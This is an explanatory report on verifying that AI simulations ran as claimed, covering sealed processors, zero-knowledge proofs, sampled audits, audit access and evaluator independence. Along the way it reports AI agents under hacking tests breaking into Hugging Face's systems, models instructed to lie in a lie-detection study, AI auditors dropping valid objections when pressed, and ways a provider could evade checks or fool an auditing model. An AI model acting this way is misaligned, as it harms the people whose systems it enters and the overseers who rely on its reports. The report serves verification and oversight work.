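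The original GPUs may be hard to find by the time someone wants a replay. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that a checker can use other hardware instead. If the provider recorded the chip type, the software versions, the size of each batch and how it divided the model among chips, a program on different hardware can imitate the original order of additions and so reproduce the rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using an emulator that is not yet optimised for speed.

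### How a sealed processor certifies a run

Suppose the provider runs the contractor's model in a trusted execution environment. The procedure could work as follows.

1. The provider loads the serving program into the sealed region, and the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program reads the weights, computes their hash and stops if it differs from the one the developer published. The provider cannot remove this check without changing the measurement.
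3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed certificate also contains a random number that the checker has just sent, so that an old certificate will not do, and a public key that the program created inside the sealed region.
4. The checker confirms the signature with the manufacturer's public records. It then compares the measurement with the hash of the program that it has read and compiled for itself.
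5. The program signs every reply with its own key, so the checker can confirm later that each of the 1,000 replies came from the certified program.

The fourth step requires a reproducible build. If the provider keeps the serving program secret, the checker can tell that the same program ran in March and in June, but not what the program does. It might, for example, add an instruction to speak favorably about taxes.

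Even the company that owns the machine cannot read the sealed region's memory. A ministry could therefore use personas based on real interviews without showing them to the provider, and the checker never sees the developer's weights.

Large models need GPUs with the same protection. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100, which is modest compared with the alternatives. But only certain Nvidia chips offer this protection, and Guo, Qu and colleagues expect that providers using other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, would have to redesign their systems at great expense. Researchers have also broken trusted execution environments, so the certificate's reliability depends on the security of the chip that signs it.

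### Putting an auditor inside

A sealed processor can run the auditor as well as the model under test. In one open-source prototype, two parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, each step of the program, the prompts for an open-weight language model, and the output that may leave the processor. Each party then encrypts its private data so that only the sealed program can read it. In the demonstration, a user submits her chat messages, and an AI company may ask what share of them concerns work but receives only the totals.

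The prototype runs on real hardware, in a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil, and outsiders can compare the running program with its public code. It tests the procedure but is not yet a secure service, because anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

The ministry and the contractor could use such a plan to examine the 1,000 personas without revealing them. The auditing model might process them all and output only a yes or no to a single question, such as whether any persona describes the tax in favourable terms. That output reveals very little about the people behind the personas.

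The auditing model may wrongly flag a persona. The contractor can then correct the wording that caused the error, or propose a second question whose answer would settle the matter. A public log records each appeal, so anyone can see if a contractor keeps submitting small changes until one passes. A dishonest contractor could also experiment on its own copy of the auditing model until it found a sentence that makes the model answer "no", then hide that sentence in a persona. Choosing the auditing model at random from several would make this harder, because the sentence would have to work on all of them.

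### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require a trusted processor. The provider proves that it knows weights that match the published hash and produce this reply from this prompt. The checker can verify this without seeing the weights.

Many such proofs rely on a property of polynomials. Suppose the provider has computed the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and wants to commit to all of them at once. It finds the polynomial that takes these values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3,

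$$f(x) = x^2 - 2x + 3$$

and publishes a commitment to it. The checker then asks for the second number. The provider answers 3 and proves that $f(x) - 3$ is exactly divisible by $x - 2$:

$$f(x) - 3 = x(x - 2)$$

If it had falsely answered 4, the division would have left a remainder of −1. The checker can test this without seeing *f*. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false equation would almost certainly fail at a point chosen at random from a very large range. In some systems, a one-time setup chooses this point and publishes only encrypted powers of it, which are enough for the test. Extra random terms can hide the numbers themselves.

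A language model's calculation consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a program can translate it into a huge set of equations. Proving them all makes the method slow. According to Cankaya, an early system called ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to produce a proof for a model of only 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM used a single A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. Cankaya reports that proving time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a 7-billion-weight model would take about ten minutes.

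*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) still used zkLLM as its benchmark for cryptographic proofs. It reports that ordinary inference with the 13-billion-weight model took about 10 seconds on the same type of GPU, so the proof took roughly 80 times as long. Checking the proof took about 4 seconds. Cankaya also cites a survey of proposals for faster hardware that could cut proving times by a factor of 10 to 100, though zkLLM already uses a GPU and may gain less.

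Proofs that take this much computation are impractical for a chat service with millions of users, but they may be tolerable for one important simulation. If each of the 1,000 citizens required one such proof, a single A100 would finish in a little over nine days, and ten A100s would finish in less than one. But the best commercial models are much larger. If the square-root rule held for a model with a trillion weights, which nobody seems to have tested, each proof would take about two hours and need many GPUs just to provide enough memory.

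The calculation that the provider proves also differs from the one it ran. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while GPUs work with rounded decimals. Converting the model to whole numbers barely reduces its quality, but where the GPU chose a word by a tiny margin, the proof may produce a different one. Cankaya suggests proving the result of a statistical comparison, such as those used for replays, or imitating the GPU's rounding inside the proof, which is still an open problem.

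Standard proofs also reveal the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers, though they hide the weights. Cankaya mentions a newer method that hides almost everything except the model's approximate size, but its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of model used mainly for images.

### Proving only a few of the replies

The provider can avoid most of the computation by proving only a random sample of its replies. In IMMACULATE, the method of Guo and colleagues, the provider first publishes a hash of the model at full precision. It records the model's scores for every token generated, which take up at most about a kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a cryptographic commitment to those scores with each reply. An auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's, and identifies itself and asks for a proof only after it has received a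 reply.

To produce the proof, the provider runs the full-precision model over the recorded reply and compares the probabilities at each token. The measure is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where *p* holds the recorded probabilities and *q* those of the full-precision model. If one gives 72% to "support" and 28% to "oppose", and the other gives 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.12. The auditor sees only the spread of these distances, so the weights remain secret.

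With Llama 3 70B, the distance was above 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit quantization, and 11% when it substituted the much smaller 8-billion-weight version. Guo and colleagues set their thresholds so strictly that they estimate fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 honest replies. With those thresholds, they detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of quantized replies and between 42% and 99% of substituted ones, depending on the model and the type of question. They extrapolated the false-alarm rate statistically, since they tested only a few thousand replies and none of the honest ones caused an alarm.

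A low detection rate is enough to catch cheating at a large service. Guo and colleagues calculate that, with 3,000 audits a day and an accusation only after four alarms, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests would be accused on at least 30% of days and almost certainly caught within a month. A fuel-tax simulation may take only an afternoon, but the contractor receives a commitment with every reply and could ask for proofs of all 1,000 replies. If the provider had quantized the model throughout, even the lowest detection rate would produce about 13 alarms, while an honest provider would hardly ever cause one. Short answers would probably produce fewer alarms because they contain fewer tokens to compare.

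Guo and colleagues found that their method reduced the provider's ordinary throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Generating the proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. Although they present the method as an alternative to trusted hardware, their prototype generated the proofs in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor. A provider could use zero-knowledge proofs instead, which require much more computation. Until it does, the ministry has to trust a chip maker.

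The main limitation for simulations is the motive that Guo and colleagues assume. They consider a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its requests to save money, and they exclude attacks that raise its costs. A provider that wanted the fuel tax to pass might willingly pay for extra computation, and if the result were close, it would need to alter only a few replies.

Baser and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving only parts of each calculation. The provider commits to the intermediate numbers in every layer of the model, using polynomials with several variables, which are faster to compute for large blocks of numbers. The checker then selects some layers and asks for particular numbers with their proofs. It recalculates those numbers from the weights and accepts small rounding differences.

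On a 13-billion-weight Llama model, this method added 0.97% of ordinary inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker. The checker did not need a GPU. The method detected 96% of the attacks in the comparison, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, the earlier fingerprint method. Proving every operation with zkLLM would detect all of them.

A provider that knows which layers the checker prefers can tamper with the others. When the checker always chose the layers that most affect the output, every attack on the remaining layers escaped detection, although only about 4% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. When it chose at random, about 20% escaped, but nearly 11% both escaped and changed the output. The checker therefore has to choose between catching more departures from the stated model and catching more of those that change the result. The second seems more important for a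 simulation, though a provider caught making harmless changes would also lose some of the ministry's trust.

TensorCommitments also requires a one-time setup, which creates the secret point at which the checker tests the polynomials. Anyone who kept that point could forge proofs, so several parties have to carry out the setup together or trust whoever does. More importantly, the checker has to receive the model's weights. The method therefore helps a checker who has an open-weight model but no GPU, but it does not solve the ministry's problem with a proprietary model.

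### When the two sides trust no common chip

A certificate from a sealed processor gives little assurance to a government that suspects the chip's manufacturer. Cankaya designed the MIRI system for rival states, such as the United States and China, that want to check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Its records are meant to identify every run of a model on the monitored machines, so they could also show which model produced a simulation that one state wanted the other to believe.

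1. Taps on the cables around a group of AI servers copy the traffic that enters and leaves. They send hashes of this traffic to the inspecting state, while the owner keeps the traffic itself. The owner receives a copy of whatever the taps send, and can check that they have sent nothing but correct hashes.
2. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the traffic that matches them.
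3. The traffic goes into a sealed facility inside the data centre, with no connection to the outside. At least three groups of machines re-run the recorded work there. The owner trusts one group, the inspecting state another and a third party the last, and each group comes from a different supply chain.
4. The machines compare their results. If they agree, a short answer in a fixed format leaves the facility, and both states see it.

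Within each group, a small, simple computer passes the inputs to fast commercial chips, but not the owner's claimed result. A compromised chip therefore cannot copy that result and can match it only by doing the calculation.

This design has an advantage over a certificate for a single run because the taps record all traffic across the boundary. If a contractor made twenty runs on the monitored servers and reported one, the records should in principle contain traces of the other nineteen. The taps would still not record runs on machines outside the boundary.

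Cankaya gives several reasons for not relying on one chip maker. A company may be unable to defend its products against foreign governments, let alone its own. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, without adding parts. Such changes are very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for about thirty years to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, both states need to trust only parts without digital logic, such as the fused glass fibres that split a light signal in two, and both can inspect these parts under a microscope.

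The design has not been built, and some of its components do not exist yet. Cankaya hopes to keep its cost below 10% of the value of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The owner might smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, so the servers need shielding and guards.

Telling a malfunction from cheating remains an open problem. A mismatch between the re-run and the recorded traffic may mean that the owner lied about what it ran, but it may also come from a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, checking software that mishandled an unusual case, or a fault like the routing error at Anthropic in 2025. If the owner can blame every mismatch on a fault, cheating carries little risk, but if the inspecting state treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

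Cankaya recommends extensive testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like. The two states should also agree on a procedure in which the owner discloses more and more information until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. Cankaya does not work out this procedure in the draft and asks experts for help. Faults also threaten the owner's secrets, because a deliberate fault can leak one bit of information, so the states would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

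The ministry's situation is easier because it probably trusts some chip makers and can choose another provider if it has doubts. For a proprietary model, a sealed processor with a published serving program seems the most practical option for now. If someone later found a flaw in the chip, an escrowed copy of the model would make it possible to replay the run.

| Method | What it can establish | Whom one has to trust | Cost |
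|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Which file the developer means | Nobody for the file's identity; the provider for its use | Negligible |
| Escrowed copy | After release, whether recorded replies fit the model | The escrow agent to keep and release the copy | Storage, then a replay |
| Trusted execution environment | Which program and weights produced a reply | The chip maker | About 20% slower on an H100 |
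| Zero-knowledge proof | That weights with the published hash produce a reply, apart from rounding | The mathematics, and in some systems the setup | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with 13 billion weights |
| IMMACULATE | Whether a provider often cheats to save money | The chip maker, in the prototype | Up to 1% of throughput; 400 to 900 times normal inference per proof |
| TensorCommitments | Whether sampled parts of a calculation fit weights that the checker has | Whoever ran the setup | 0.97% for the provider, 0.12% for the checker |
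| MIRI design | Which work ran on the monitored servers | One's own machines, plus guards and inspectors | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost; not yet built |

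## What access and independence an auditor needs

The checks described so far use logs, seeds, weights and certificates, and whoever holds these can refuse to share them. The contractor has the program, the personas and the record of its runs. The provider has the serving records, and the developer has the weights and the training data. The argument for mirror runs depends on a checker being able to get enough of this material and publish its findings, even if the contractor, the developer or the ministry would prefer that it didn't.

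### Kinds of access

Auditors usually distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the answers, such as the probability of each token. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, so the auditor can repeat every step of the calculation. Auditors may also need material from outside the model, such as documents, logs, training data and conversations with staff. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has complete white-box access but may know nothing about its training data.

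| Check of the fuel-tax simulation | Access to the model | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Recount of the answers | None | All the replies and the counting rule |
| Fresh run | Black-box, to the same version | The program, personas and settings |
| Replay with Token-DiFR | White-box, or grey-box if the checker trusts whoever supplies the scores | The full log, the seeds and the sampling code |
| Inspection of internals for a trained-in bias | White-box | Training data and records, if the developer will share them |

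An auditor can do a fresh run with an ordinary customer's access, but a replay requires more cooperation from the provider. If the service is deterministic, the provider could let customers replay a run by accepting the old seed. But a provider that substituted a cheaper model in the original run could use the same substitute in the replay and return identical text. To rule this out, the auditor needs its own copy of the weights or a certificate from a sealed processor.

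Some tampering leaves traces only in the paperwork. Suppose the contractor surveyed the 1,000 citizens twenty times, with one request per citizen, and reported the best run. The weights would not reveal the other nineteen runs, but the provider's bill would show 20,000 requests where the log shows 1,000. The contractor could hide the extra runs by using a second account, so the bill is useful only if the checker can find out about all the accounts.

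### How much deeper access helps

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and jointly varied the depth of access, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds. If two combinations work equally well, an auditor can in principle trade one resource for another, for example by accepting more queries in place of access to the model's internals.

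The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no based on five numbers, one of which marks the person's group. The probe received between 4 and 100 of a classifier's answers and estimated the gap between the two groups' average predictions. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the answers, so access to the internals adds little. The ministry's 58% is also an average of answers, so a checker who wants to know whether it is typical should ask for more runs before asking for the weights.

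The second audit involves something closer to tampering. The developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one, as if a contractor asked the citizens about better buses and recorded their replies as answers about fuel prices. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, the dishonest developer picked the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

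When the probe had access only to the final yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Among the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and answer, the last added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first another 0.05. With all of the layers, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is still a weak test. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement, and larger probes rarely helped.

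A checker may still be able to detect swapped questions from a language model's answers. The classifiers in the experiment were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and a bare yes or no reveals very little about the question. But if a citizen replies "I could live with it if the buses improved", that suggests the question mentioned buses. The experiment is more relevant if the log contains only "support" and "oppose", because the checker cannot tell from any single answer which question the contractor asked. The checker can still put the published question to the same model and compare the totals.

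The probes also never had the weights, only the internal numbers that the developer reported, which in the dishonest cases came from the substituted input. A checker with the weights could run the stated question and see the result. Goyal and colleagues propose adding weights and training data to later versions of the experiment.

The third audit tested whether a probe could detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the probe's average AUROC.

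| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Across all the combinations, the first hidden layer the auditor could see, nearest the output, added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Most of the benefit of white-box access therefore came from a small part of it, which a developer might be more willing to share than the whole model. However, from the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, the only one of the four models for which deeper layers kept helping. A rule that gave auditors the same access to every model would therefore leave them with quite different chances of catching a lie, depending on the model.

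The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data, for example when a model denied knowing something because the user had announced a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest replies would catch about 95% of the familiar lies but only 15% of the unfamiliar ones. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. More training data usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the familiar lies, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

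A developer that had secretly trained its model to favour fuel taxes would not give an auditor labelled examples of the bias, so the auditor would have to use a detector built for something else. Deeper access can still help a lot. In an earlier auditing game, a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only black-box access missed.

Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. But their trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so every combination looks somewhat better than an auditor with a single attempt should expect.

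### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A competitor who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and training data and customers' logs can contain personal information. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used ordinary access to infer a commercial model's characteristics, recover text from its training data or train a cheaper imitation.

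Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. They propose giving AI auditors "deep, secure access" to non-public information, in proportion to what the auditors have to establish. Highly sensitive material might go only to some members of the team, who would read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could summarise or analyse it and pass on only its conclusions.

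The auditor also has secrets to protect, such as test prompts that a dishonest provider must not be able to recognise. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in a 2025 position paper cited by Goyal and colleagues that effective outside evaluation of proprietary systems requires mutual privacy, which a sealed processor could provide.

On-site work protects the developer but not the auditor, because the developer owns the computers on which the auditor prepares its tests. It also makes it harder for a third party to repeat the work, since only a report leaves the building. For a single simulation, the checker could ask for something narrower, such as the model's token scores on the 1,000 recorded replies. It could then measure the margins without holding the weights, but it would have to trust the developer to compute the scores on the right model.

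Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to open its model negotiate with the auditor, offering more queries or computing power instead. By their results, this would work for the first audit, where queries mattered more than access. It would fail for the second when only the final answer is visible, because adding queries did not help. For detecting lies, 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers gave a slightly worse result than 100 transcripts with access to one. An auditor therefore has to know which kind of question it is trying to answer before accepting such a trade.

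### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what terms one outside team got. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms in detail.

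The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August to look at more data. They had agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of the company's own investigation.

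Goyal and colleagues could not query the main model involved, which they acknowledge as one of the limits on their investigation. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. A decision that makes sense for security can therefore prevent a replay. Goyal and colleagues also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set of data.

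OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased other passages. They stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

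The most useful lesson for simulations is that an auditor needs to be able to check whether the logs are complete. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity.

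A checker of the fuel-tax simulation could use the same method if the provider kept its own record of requests. The checker would choose 100 requests from that record and look for them in the contractor's log. If the log contained only one of twenty equally long runs, about 95 of the 100 requests would be missing.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents driven by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including one that overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure. The researchers found no case of deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed one. OpenAI had also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that increase, they could hardly have analysed the material in time, so a right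 to see the logs would have been of limited use without the computing power to process them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked them to change any. But even an unpaid auditor has a reason to soften its criticism if it depends on developers to invite it back.

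A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how financial dependence affects auditors. Outside auditors there had to certify whether firms complied with environmental rules. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that the auditors' reports were less reliable when the firms selected and paid them. The incentive is the same if a contractor hires the checker of its own fuel-tax simulation, because a checker who finds problems may lose the next contract to one who does not.

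The contractor could also persuade the auditor to drop a valid objection. Strange Loop Canon tested this on AI auditors in 150 invented cases, in which an AI system had some evidence for a decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a first verdict, and in most versions of the test the other system could then reply. In about 12% of cases, an auditor that had first objected later approved the decision without receiving new evidence, often adding a caveat. Instructing the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. The auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases without a reply. If the true rate were 12%, that would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

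If the contractor blames a software update for a mismatch in a mirror run, the checker should ask for evidence of the update before changing its verdict. The contractor still needs a chance to reply, since the checker may have made the mistake.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a set period before moving between auditing a company and working for it. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want policymakers to set up a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from such a system, though they would also have to follow its rules.

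Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second is the near-term goal for the leading developers, and requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. These levels cover a whole company, including all its models, security and decision-making. A simulation has a limited number of inputs and one reported result, so a checker may be able to rule out some kinds of deception, such as an altered total, much sooner.

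In a public simulation, the ministry also has an interest in the result. If it wants the tax, it may be as pleased with 58% as the contractor is, and a checker it appoints would have little reason to challenge that figure. Luo and colleagues' rule that whoever commissions a simulation must not control its validation would exclude the ministry as well as the contractor. A national audit office or a parliamentary committee could instead choose the checker from a list drawn up before anyone knows the result, and pay it a fixed fee whatever it finds.

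### Who decides what to publish

An auditor that is otherwise independent may still be unable to report what it found. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR called the evaluation independent. The disclosure lets readers judge that claim, but they cannot know what the post would have contained if OpenAI's approval had not been required.

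That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had still been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

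Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

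More than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out the minimum conditions evaluators ask for: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The two sides' public positions are close, since hardly anyone argues that an auditor should publish a company's trade secrets. But the same information can be both a trade secret and the main evidence of manipulation. If a provider adds a confidential system prompt that makes the artificial citizens more favorable toward taxes, the auditor cannot explain the higher support without describing the prompt. The provider could then justify redacting that description, perhaps sincerely, as protecting its intellectual property.

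As a compromise, the checker could report publicly that it found an undisclosed instruction and how much support changed without it, but give the exact wording only to a body bound by confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for safety audits, with a redacted report for the public and the full one for the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. For the simulation, the full report should also go to someone outside the provider, because the provider's board has no particular duty to the taxpayers.

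### Evaluators inside the companies

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to place researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, model checkpoints (versions saved during training) and conversations with staff.

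Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like" access in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of that, because OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which employees they may speak to. Transluce, one of the four assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its arrangement is not comparable to an employee's.

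Transluce's terms with OpenAI are unusually specific. Its staff were due to begin six weeks of work in early December. They were to have access to selected safety evaluations and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the assessment. It may reject team members, decline requests for more access and ask for redactions. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

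A restriction like that last one would let a developer publish an unreleased model's forecast of a policy's effects while keeping an assessor's findings about the model from the public.

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined.

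A rule like this protects readers against rumours. It also means that if an employee reveals that the company served a different model in March, the assessor can treat this as a lead but can't publish it as a finding unless the records support it. An assessor inside the company therefore has an advantage over one testing from outside, because they can ask for those records.

The four projects concern the behaviour of OpenAI's models and the safeguards and evaluations that the company applies to them. None of them checks a customer's simulation. But an embedded assessor would be well placed to tell a ministry which model and system prompt the provider used for the contractor's account on a given day. This would not reveal the weights or any other customer's data, and one assessor could do it for many simulations. OpenAI would have to agree to add the task, and the assessor would have to be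 free to report a mismatch.

### What the law requires

Much of this access depends on the companies' consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The White House has a framework for evaluating advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details, so outsiders could not find out what the government checks. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September includes independent evaluation among its four measures but, according to Reuters, does not explain how to carry it out.

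Goyal and colleagues cite laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or related assessments for automated hiring tools, companion chatbots and online services. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines these so narrowly that the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. Even if it had, the duty to report it would not have given outsiders the right to re-run the model.

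The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would go further by creating licensed Independent Verification Organizations outside the AI companies. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill and say these organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wants a civilian agency in charge, where AI oversight "can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

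As described, the bill would not directly help a critic of the fuel-tax simulation, because a doubtful poll of artificial citizens is not a catastrophe. It might help indirectly by creating a profession of licensed auditors with secure ways to examine proprietary models. Freedman and Hadfield also hope it would create a market for verification. The Gujarat experiment suggests how such a market could go wrong if companies chose their own verifiers, so the rules for selecting and paying verifiers would matter as much as the licences.

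Lawsuits are another way to obtain records. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro. Courts can order a company to produce documents it would never show in a voluntary audit, but this usually takes far longer than a ministry can wait before deciding on a tax.

### Access through the contract

As the contractor's customer, a ministry can make access a condition of payment without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly in areas such as health and defence, and a ministry could set similar conditions for a simulation that informs a tax. The contract could require the contractor to deliver the specification and the complete log before learning who will check them, and to open its billing records for every account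 it used. It could also let the checker send test requests through the contractor's account during the run.

The same contract should give the auditor the right to publish. It should list what the contractor may redact, such as the personal details behind a persona, and name somebody other than the contractor to settle disputes. It should also set a publication deadline that falls before the ministry decides.

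The contractor can promise only the access it controls. If it uses a proprietary model, it cannot offer the weights, and a commercial provider may not change its terms for one small customer. The ministry could then require either a provider that certifies its runs in a sealed processor or an open-weight model, which might give lower-quality results. With an open-weight model and a published log, a university group or a newspaper with enough hardware could replay the 1,000 answers without anyone's permission, even if the ministry never commissioned a check.

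## What a faithful copy of a very large model cannot show

Suppose that the contractor and the provider are both honest, but the developer has secretly trained the model to favour fuel taxes. For a typical artificial citizen, an unbiased version would give "support" and "oppose" the same score. The training has raised the score of "support" by 0.32. At a temperature of 1, the share in favour is then

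$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.32}} \approx 0.58$$

so the contractor reports 58% instead of 50%.

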